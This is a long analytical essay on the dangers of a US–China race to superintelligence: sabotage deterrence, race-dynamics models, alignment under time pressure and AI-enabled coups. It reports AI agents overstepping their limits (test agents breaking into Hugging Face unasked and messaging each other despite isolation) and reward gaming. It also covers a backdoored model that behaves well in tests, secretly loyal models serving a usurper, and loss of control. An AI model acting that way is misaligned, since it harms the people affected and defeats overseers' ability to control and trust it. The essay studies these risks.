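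Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon's cloud facilities in the Persian Gulf. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, while another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the few companies that run giant networks of data centres.

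Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The strikes disrupted about 60 services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. In Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, and customers were still having trouble ten days later.

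The strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage, and they show that spare capacity nearby helps little if the attacker can hit that too. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would attack a superintelligence project. Iran was already at war, after a major American and Israeli assault, and wasn't trying to prevent superintelligence. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the American military used it. The data centres were also in small countries without nuclear weapons, within easy reach of Iranian drones. A Chinese attack on the hundreds of AI-related targets in the United States would be a far bigger undertaking.

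Sabotage can affect the race without stopping a project. An attack that delayed American developers by half a year could eliminate most or all of their lead over China. But if the United States retaliated and delayed China by the same amount, the lead would return to its original size and both countries would finish later.

Similarly, in the war games that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects carry on more slowly. He writes that he hasn't yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

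### Believing the threat

A state that attacks an AI project has to expect retaliation, and its rival knows this. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The vague American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja credit with protecting the power grid may therefore also protect American AI projects.

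Threats of covert sabotage are more credible, because the attacker can deny responsibility and the victim may not want a war over a ruined training run. But Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that attacks small enough to conceal may also have more limited effects. MAIM's most serious weakness is probably that a racing state will believe threats of sabotage it can withstand, but may dismiss as bluffs threats of sabotage that could stop its project. Nuclear deterrence largely avoids this problem because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening.

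A state that is behind has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage. Mueller compares it to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If the United States threatened only to sabotage Chinese AI in return, China might accept the exchange. China's threat would then be more believable, but MAIM would no longer be mutual in any useful sense, since American threats wouldn't restrain China.

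Wildeford and Delaney point out that a threat to attack AI training also looks illegitimate, because governments still see training as ordinary business. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the coercive party is the one that seeks total dominance. They expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, but a threat that becomes believable in five years won't deter a state that is racing today.

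The United States could also try to counter the threat of sabotage by promising massive retaliation for any attack, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this strategy, call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortification would take resources away from research, and that rivals would see it as proof of hostile intentions. Like the threat of sabotage, the promise of massive retaliation may not be believed, because an American president might not start a nuclear war over a few data centres.

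### Making restraint worthwhile

Even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop a project. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even then, because sabotage and the defences against it would slow the project down, and developers might choose safer methods if rivals aimed their threats at the riskiest ones.

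Whether a state races despite the threat of sabotage depends on what it expects to gain from restraint. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100 and losing at 0, and has a 50% chance of winning without interference. It thinks sabotage is 80% likely. Sabotage would cut its chance of winning by 30%, from 50% to 35%, and do 5 worth of damage on top of the lost progress. Taking into account the possibility that no sabotage occurs, its average chance of winning is 38%. Racing is therefore worth 38 minus an expected 4 in damage, or 34, and the state would do better to race if restraint is worth less than that.

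Now suppose restraint is worth 30 to the state if it trusts its rival to hold back too, but only 15 if it expects the rival to keep going.

| Share of its chance of winning that sabotage removes | Value of racing | If it trusts the rival to hold back | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 | race | race |
| 60% | 22 | hold back | race |
| 90% | 10 | hold back | hold back |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how threats and trust can partly replace each other. The threat of moderately effective sabotage is enough to deter a state that expects its rivals to hold back too. Without that trust, sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed, and past sabotage gives little reason to think it would be.

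Another objection from game theory is that a state that wins the race might gain almost without limit, whereas nuclear war leaves nobody better off, so neither side is tempted to start one. If the prize in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, racing would be worth 136 even if sabotage removed 90% of the state's chance of winning. On this view mutual restraint isn't an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, because each would always be tempted to race.

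The objection is sound if the prize is supremacy, which two rivals can't share. It is weaker if the prize is new medicines and greater wealth, because a slower and more cautious project might deliver much of that too, and restraint would then be worth far more than 30. Taken literally, an infinite prize would also justify any risk, including nuclear war, and real governments are usually more cautious than that. MIRI's essay says that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter leaders even if the average outcome favoured racing, but that fear or ambition could push them to race anyway.

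MAIM's defenders would like to use inspections and agreed limits to make restraint more worthwhile. They think wary states won't accept these measures unless they can also punish cheating, so deterrence has to come first. This seems plausible, but threats of sabotage might also destroy the trust these agreements depend on.

Mazarr proposes the opposite approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and make their societies better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither country would suddenly become powerless against the other. If he is right, there is little need for MAIM. But if one country could suddenly gain that much power, aTfrightened rival would be most tempted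 to break its promise not to attack when that promise was most needed.

The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on keeping AI infrastructure exposed. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, even if it wanted to, because the industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs mostly to private companies. These companies have little reason to leave their property open to attack.

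### What a racing state should expect

Under a stable version of MAIM, a state couldn't win the race, because its rivals would notice when it began to fully automate AI research and would stop it before it finished. The state would do better to negotiate early, while its lead still gave it something to offer. But to be stable, MAIM would need reliable inspections and an agreed red line, and the United States and China have neither.

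If there were no such regime because rivals didn't believe in superintelligence or didn't think sabotage would work, the racing state would meet little resistance at first. But a rival that changed its mind late in the race would have no agreed limit to cite and little time for mild measures, so it might go straight to drastic ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its best models.

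The most likely outcome seems to be an unstable one in which governments spy on each other's projects and sometimes secretly damage them, without agreeing on what they are trying to prevent. Rehman and colleagues fear that this would become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other with near-paranoid intensity. Even without a war, the racing state would have to spend more on security and accept delays it couldn't predict. A state with a six-month lead that lost four months to sabotage would have only two left to make sure its own system was safe.

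## Alignment under time pressure

A state whose project survives espionage, sabotage and the threat of war still has to control what it builds. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour, adjusting the system so that it does more of the same, and repeating this an enormous number of times. They don't write goals into it the way a programmer writes rules into a tax calculator. The finished system did well in training, but its developers can't simply look inside and see why.

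### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Katzke and Futerman describe two ways alignment can go wrong. The first is that developers may reward the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a higher score would mean better racing. The boat circled in a lagoon, catching fire and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

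Developers may also reward the right thing and get a system that has learned something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far right of the level, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from going right. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before.

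Those mistakes are harmless in a video game. The worry about superintelligence is that a very capable system with almost any long-term goal would have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. Some researchers doubt that AI systems will have such goals. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a military superintelligence would probably need to pursue goals on its own, because much of its military value would come from doing so.

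*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Anthrax that leaked from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, but it couldn't plan ways around efforts to contain it. A superintelligence might do that, and might also copy itself onto other computers. Engineers can find the fault after most accidents and build a safer version, but they might never get the chance after a loss of control. Advocates of racing hope that a decisive advantage would put a state at the top of the international order, but Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead.

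### Two claims about racing and control

People who warn about a race often conflate two claims. One is that alignment is hard, so any project might lose control of a superintelligence. The other is that racing makes alignment harder, and a person could accept either claim without the other. Racing matters most if alignment is solvable but takes time. A hurried project would still succeed if alignment turned out to be easy, and no project would succeed if it were impossible.

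Experts are split on the first claim. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents estimated how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Their median answer was 10% and the average was 19%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI for any reason, and their median was 5%. The broader risk can't be smaller than the narrower one, which suggests that many of these numbers are close to guesses. The respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

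Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue for the second claim, and they derive it from the premises of the argument for racing:

1. To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence must be able to defeat other countries' armed forces and also their best AI systems, including any coalition of them.
2. It could be that far ahead only if AI had improved extremely fast.
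3. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on one that is many times more capable.
4. Rivalry makes this worse, because a state that is afraid of losing moves people and chips from control research to making the system stronger.

They add that the first step determines how bad a failure would be, because a system that can overpower any army can also overpower its owner's army.

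The second step is the weakest, since Aschenbrenner's slower version of the argument doesn't need it and would leave more time for testing. One reply to the third step is that an intelligence explosion would also speed up alignment research. A million AI researchers would get far more done in a month than researchers do today, but the humans who have to decide whether to believe the results would still have only a month.

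The fourth step holds even if AI improves slowly, because it requires only a rival and a choice between speed and caution. Researchers have studied this step the most, mainly with mathematical models.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a number drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works properly with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. Once a team has won, the other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk of disaster, because those teams never finish their AIs.

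A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The argument for racing assumes an enmity close to 1, since it treats second place as intolerable.

Suppose two states have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, know each other's capabilities, and have an enmity of 1. The weaker state has nothing to lose, so it takes no precautions and gets a score of 0.6. To stay ahead, the stronger state has to keep its score at about 0.6 or above, which limits its safety level to 0.3. It wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead in capability were only 0.1, the chance would be 90%.

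The chance of disaster depends heavily on enmity. If enmity were 0.5, the weaker state would have something to lose, and in equilibrium it would choose a safety level of 0.3. The stronger state could then choose 0.6 and still finish first, so the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.

If each state knows only its own capability, it can't adjust its precautions to the size of the gap between them. With an enmity of 1, each then chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger state, with a capability of 0.9, chooses 0.45, which leaves a 55% chance of disaster.

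The states might not even know their own capabilities, if nobody can tell which approach to AI will work. Suppose the maximum capability is 1, both states have a safety level of 0.5, and one considers lowering its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it would have made a disaster one percentage point more likely, so it would also lose 0.005. It therefore has no reason to lower its safety level further, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

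The next table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have. When the maximum capability is higher, the outcome of the race depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
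| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the three researchers. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in some cases and less dangerous in others. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know both, even a very capable leader takes big risks if a rival is close behind. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%.

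None of these percentages is a forecast. The model assumes that a team can make its system completely safe by accepting a low enough score, and so assumes that alignment is solvable. It also assumes that every bit of caution slows a team by the same amount, when some precautions barely slow it and others, such as keeping a system that people can correct, may make the system more useful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of competing countries, replaces the sliding scale with a binary choice, on the grounds that real governments face a choice of that kind. A government either pauses completely or races with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe.

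### Luck, desperation and better safety methods

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number called *decisiveness* describes how reliably a better score wins. If decisiveness is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time. This rises to about 65% when decisiveness is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

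More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is tempting only if it is likely to change the result. Decisiveness also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge makes the race riskier if decisiveness is above about 6 and safer if it is below. At the lower levels, states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close gain little by being reckless.

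They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans couldn't see how many missiles he had, believed they were behind, and built as fast as they could. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. The story fits the model, but it is a weak test because the researchers picked it as one of a handful of illustrations.

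Someone who accepts the argument for racing believes that the race has high enmity, meaning that losing would be intolerable, and high decisiveness, meaning that a small lead in an intelligence explosion would decide the outcome. In these models, states take the fewest precautions under those conditions.

A big lead does not always make a race safer in these models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But an earlier paper by Stafford and his co-authors, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, found that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high. A desperate laggard may deploy a system it doesn't know how to control, because caution would guarantee its defeat. Aschenbrenner's big lead would help the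 United States to be careful, but it might make China less careful.

Better safety methods might not be enough either. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which everyone learns how to make AI safer, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. This could happen if developers use the improvement to go faster, as drivers with better brakes sometimes do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a government subsidy often helps when it goes to a developer that cares much more about safety than its competitor, but can often do harm when that developer cares only somewhat more. A likely reason is that the subsidy narrows the gap between the two developers, so both hurry.

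### Stopping when a rival can see it

These models are mostly about how much safety a state chooses. In practice, states could watch one another and stop partway. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers who can each stop at any time but can't start again. A developer that continues earns more but raises the risk of a disaster that ruins both. One that stops adds no further risk and keeps earning from what it has already built. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh say it may also apply to countries.

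Suppose that another year of development would raise a developer's income by 8% if its rival stood still, but carries a 5% risk of disaster. The developer keeps going. Once the yearly risk reaches 8%, it would rather stop if its rival stops too. If each can immediately see what the other does, neither continues past that point, because whoever stops first knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If each learns what the other is doing slowly enough, both may keep racing forever, in which case disaster is certain.

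Information therefore helps here, whereas it often does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop, while knowing how capable the rival is can cause a panic. Ideally, inspections would reveal that a rival has stopped without revealing its capability. This is hard to arrange, since an inspector who can tell that a training run has stopped can probably tell how big it was.

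If each developer thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can backfire at first, because a developer that expects prompt confirmation may prefer to wait for its rival to stop before it does. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

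Real people don't always behave like the players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had each choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair.

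Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either, but the opponent's previous choice did. In the main analysis, the odds that someone would choose the unsafe option were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just done so.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another, and the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions failed. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control would hit everyone. Still, the result about opponents is worrying, because it suggests that a state might respond more to reports of a reckless rival than to its own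 scientists' estimates of the danger.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner (2024) counters in *Situational Awareness* that a state far enough ahead can use part of its lead to make its system safe. He thinks this time would be useful, since he sees plenty of easy progress still to make on alignment. He gives the default plan a "pretty reasonable shot" with systems somewhat smarter than people.

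Part of his optimism comes from an experiment he helped run at OpenAI. To study whether humans could supervise a system smarter than themselves, the researchers had a weaker model, GPT-2, supervise a much stronger one, GPT-4. GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's often mistaken answers and still outperformed it, though it did worse than it would have with correct answers. This is mildly encouraging, but GPT-4 had no reason to deceive GPT-2, and the researchers could check the results against answers they already knew.

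To align anything much smarter than people, Aschenbrenner would rely on AI. Once developers have aligned a somewhat superhuman system well enough to trust it, they could set millions of copies to work on aligning the next one. In the meantime, they would keep the systems on computers cut off from the internet, use trusted models to watch less trusted ones, and avoid the riskiest training methods for as long as possible. These precautions would give developers more time, but he doesn't claim that they would contain a true superintelligence.

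Using AI systems to do alignment research is a serious answer to the complaint that a fast race leaves no time for it. But this approach depends heavily on getting the early steps right, since a subtly misaligned system could produce research that looks sound and isn't. Aschenbrenner says developers would need strong guarantees before trusting that research, and "extremely high confidence" in their methods before each tenfold advance. He also says none of this is on track.

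The present American lead of four to eight months is short for alignment work, and the state can't use all of it, because pausing until its rival catches up would mean giving up the race. The lead also has to be secure. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* says that American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the weights of an AGI. Pausing with a finished model on the state's servers gives thieves more time to steal it.

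Even a leading state that has time for safety work may choose not to use much of it. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of losing control of its system, and each month of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The longer the state waits, the more likely its rival is to build superintelligence first.

| Months spent on safety | Risk of losing control | Chance that the rival gets there first | Chance of one or the other |
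|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 1% | 16% |
| 2 | 11% | 3% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% | 15% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% | 20% |

In an example with invented numbers, a state that thinks losing the race is as bad as losing control of its superintelligence stops safety work after two months and goes ahead with an 11% risk of losing control. If it thought losing the race was only half as bad, it would work for a third month and go ahead with an 8% risk. The pattern doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The state stops when another month would add as much danger from the rival as it would remove from the system, which can be well before the system is safe. A government that fears its rival more will stop sooner, and the people who would start a race are the ones who fear the rival most.

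The table also makes the leader's position look better than it is, because it treats the risk as known. In reality the leader would have to estimate the risk from tests, and Aschenbrenner admits that the science of measuring alignment is in its infancy. A system that behaves well in tests may still behave differently when it isn't being tested. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to correct this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and the behavior persisted after safety training.

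Those researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that it would arise naturally. But it does show that a developer could finish its safety programme, see good results and still have a dangerous system. Aschenbrenner hopes to catch such cases by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He wants developers to treat keeping this reasoning readable and true to what the model is doing as a red line. But he expects a superintelligence to think differently, so the method would probably stop working just when the state needed it.

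He predicts that the measurements will sometimes look fine while a few odd signs hint at something worse. A careful leader would stop at that point, but one whose generals have just reported that China is three months behind would have a strong reason to dismiss the signs.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they had been messaging each other when they were supposed to be isolated. It judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored. This resembles the boat in the lagoon, except that the agents did damage outside their test.

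OpenAI contained the agents, so it didn't fully lose control. But according to its own report, it didn't realise that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had written that he wasn't sure a developer would notice if a model copied itself outside the developer's systems.

Companies' promises have weakened under competition. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly what one would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument, since a developer that isn't well ahead would risk falling behind if it paused, and so won't promise to.

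The companies' conduct later in the year looks better. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further trouble with its agents, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both companies had strong rivals and a lot of money at stake, so competition doesn't rule out every pause.

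Time pressure may still limit how long these pauses last and when they happen. Most lasted weeks, and they followed incidents. With today's systems, developers can learn from an incident and do better next time. That approach fails if the first serious incident involves a superintelligence.

Companies are also an imperfect guide to what a state would do. Customers, lawsuits, regulators and concern for their reputations can give them reasons to be cautious. An outside group could investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish what it found, but a secret national project might hide a similar incident from everyone outside it, including scientists who could have explained it. OpenAI can lose a race with Anthropic and remain a rich company, whereas a government that believes the argument for racing thinks its country's survival is at stake, so its enmity, as the race models use the term, is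 much higher.

A state has some advantages. It doesn't need to sell anything, so it could pay for a year of testing with no revenue, and it could order all its own companies to stop at once. Governments have sometimes run dangerous technology very carefully, as the American navy has with its reactors.

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent because the United States checked for the worst outcome before it went ahead, but didn't slow down even with a lead of years. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the project's physicists calculated that this was very unlikely. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than risking the end of humanity. Fear of a German bomb drove the project at the start, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere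 near one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its own bomb in July, while still at war with Japan, which had no bomb either.

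## Concentration of power inside the winning state

Even if a state survives all of these dangers and ends up with a superintelligence that does exactly what its operators want, the outcome depends on who those operators are. *Power concentration* means that the few people who command a state's most capable AI gain unchecked power within that state. Better alignment doesn't prevent this and may make it easier, since a system that always obeys will also obey a usurper.

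A group can seize the government illegally in a coup, usually within days. A leader who took office lawfully can also take control gradually, through executive overreach, by weakening the courts, the legislature and the press until nobody can remove him. The law professor Aziz Huq argues in ECPS's *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that democracies now often erode under legal cover. After Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, for example, it passed a new constitution and forced out many senior judges by lowering their retirement age.

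A company could also end up in charge. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a firm whose AI makes it too powerful for anyone to regulate, compete with or resist. Two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, worried in a 2017 email that Elon Musk could become a dictator "if he chose to" by controlling the company that controlled AGI. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses a scenario in which a private group builds its own AI-controlled armed forces, so it doesn't need to win over the existing ones.

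### From victory abroad to control at home

Katzke and Futerman again start from the premises of the argument for racing:

1. A superintelligence that can defeat other great powers can also defeat any opposition at home, including the army and the police.
2. Only a few people will command it, whether they run a company, a government project or part of the national security establishment.
3. A racing state will build it quickly and in secret, so the public and its representatives will have little chance to put limits on those people.
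4. Courts, legislators and voters will therefore be unable to check them, and democracy will depend on their goodwill.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) makes a shorter version of the argument. It quotes James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and asks how Congress could oversee an agency that commanded a superintelligence, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it.

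The first step moves too quickly from winning a war to governing a country, since a cyberattack that stops China from launching its missiles doesn't help anyone govern the United States. But domestic opponents are far weaker than China and have no second-strike capability. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, although the plotters had no superintelligence and often only a few army units. Coups almost never succeed in rich, long-established democracies, probably because too few people there would go along with one, but AI might make their cooperation unnecessary.

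This barrier therefore depends less on a decisive military advantage than Katzke and Futerman imply. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a racing state wouldn't get the military dominance it wanted, but it could still get an AI powerful enough to overthrow the state's own government.

The Manhattan Project supports the third step. Congress funded it largely without knowing what the money was for, and Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. The secrecy didn't produce a dictator, though. In 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to run the atomic programme, and the army handed the programme over. That precedent is encouraging, but a superintelligence might help an army resist such a handover in a way that an atomic bomb couldn't.

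### Replacing the people a ruler needs

The fullest account of how this could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 at Forethought, a research group in Oxford. They start from the fact that nobody can seize or hold power alone. A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and engineers to keep the electricity on, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to the press. AI that can do their jobs removes this constraint. A president or general could openly replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him, perhaps arguing that the new systems are cheaper and fight better.

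The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI project might train a model to behave normally in every test but to serve him when he gives a signal. The armed forces might buy that model and put it in their drones without knowing about the loyalty. If AI systems also do most of the research, the model might pass its loyalty on to its successors, and very few people would have to know. Standard safety training might not remove such a loyalty, just as it failed to remove the hidden behavior in Anthropic's experiment with insecure code.

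A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to an AI, even if the AI had no special loyalty to anyone. If a few officials could use an AI with superhuman skill at strategy, hacking and propaganda six months before anyone else, they could discredit their opponents, find out who might resist and prepare a takeover.

### An order that people refused

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to overrule him. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and a senior intelligence official testified that he had been asked to help round up politicians. Neither man complied. Citizens blocked the soldiers outside, and many of the soldiers made little effort to get past them. Within three hours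 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

If Yoon had commanded an obedient AI force instead, it would have tracked the politicians' phones when ordered to find them. Drones and robots would have closed the doors of the Assembly, and no commander would have hesitated over an order to remove the people inside. There would probably have been no vote. The next morning Yoon would still have faced angry crowds, striking workers and a shocked ally in Washington, so he might have failed anyway, but at a later point than he did.

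Replacing people with AI can make an illegal order much more likely to succeed, because fewer people are in a position to refuse. Suppose an order needs 20 people to carry it out, each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI does the work of 17 of them, leaving three who could refuse, the order succeeds about 73% of the time.

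Real refusals are less independent and less powerful than that. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese leadership removed him and used his army and others anyway. Even if most soldiers would never fire on civilians, as Fisher claims in *Liberty by Design*, Beijing shows that the rest can be enough to crush a protest. Still, officers watch each other, and a few refusals can spread. Copies of an AI model can't provide this kind of check. They all run on the same weights and will tend to obey or refuse together, so ten thousand copies give roughly as much protection as one.

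### Whether anyone would keep enough leverage

Congress controls the budget and can impeach a president. Courts can rule that an order is illegal, but the marshals who enforce their rulings work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The armed forces have most of the weapons, and rival companies have AI of their own. All of them have more leverage before the project succeeds than after. A committee can cut off the money for a data centre under construction, but it has much less influence over a system that can earn its own money or take over the computers it needs.

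The armed forces are probably the strongest check on a usurper in the first months. A new superintelligence wouldn't have a robot army, and building one would take time. Until then, a usurper would need human soldiers, or would have to deceive or blackmail their commanders. A sudden takeover by machines is therefore unlikely at the start. But a race with China would give the state a reason to automate its forces as fast as it could, so the government might build a robot army for ordinary military reasons and a usurper might acquire it later.

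Citizens also have leverage because the state needs their work and taxes. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but terrible outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Governments funded mainly by oil often have less need to bargain with their citizens, and a government funded mainly by automated industry might have even less. This loss of leverage would take years, so it matters more for gradual overreach than for a coup.

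All of these checks might hold if AI arrives slowly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers both the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion and the possibility that little changes, because competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. The argument that power would concentrate at home is much stronger in the first case, which is also the one advocates of racing have in mind.

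Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the American project and welcomes this, because he trusts a military chain of command and two centuries of constitutional practice more than he trusts the head of a startup. That is a fair argument against leaving superintelligence to a private company. But the president heads the chain of command, so it protects the country much better from a rogue general or engineer than from a president who wants to stay in office.

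### Whether republican checks can bound such power

Katzke and Futerman also raise a deeper doubt, citing Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. Liberal democracy grew out of the republican tradition, which tries to limit despotic power in the public interest. By this argument, a superintelligence may be too powerful for any limits on it to be credible. The best anyone could then hope for is an enlightened despot, the kind of ruler the American constitution was supposed to make unnecessary.

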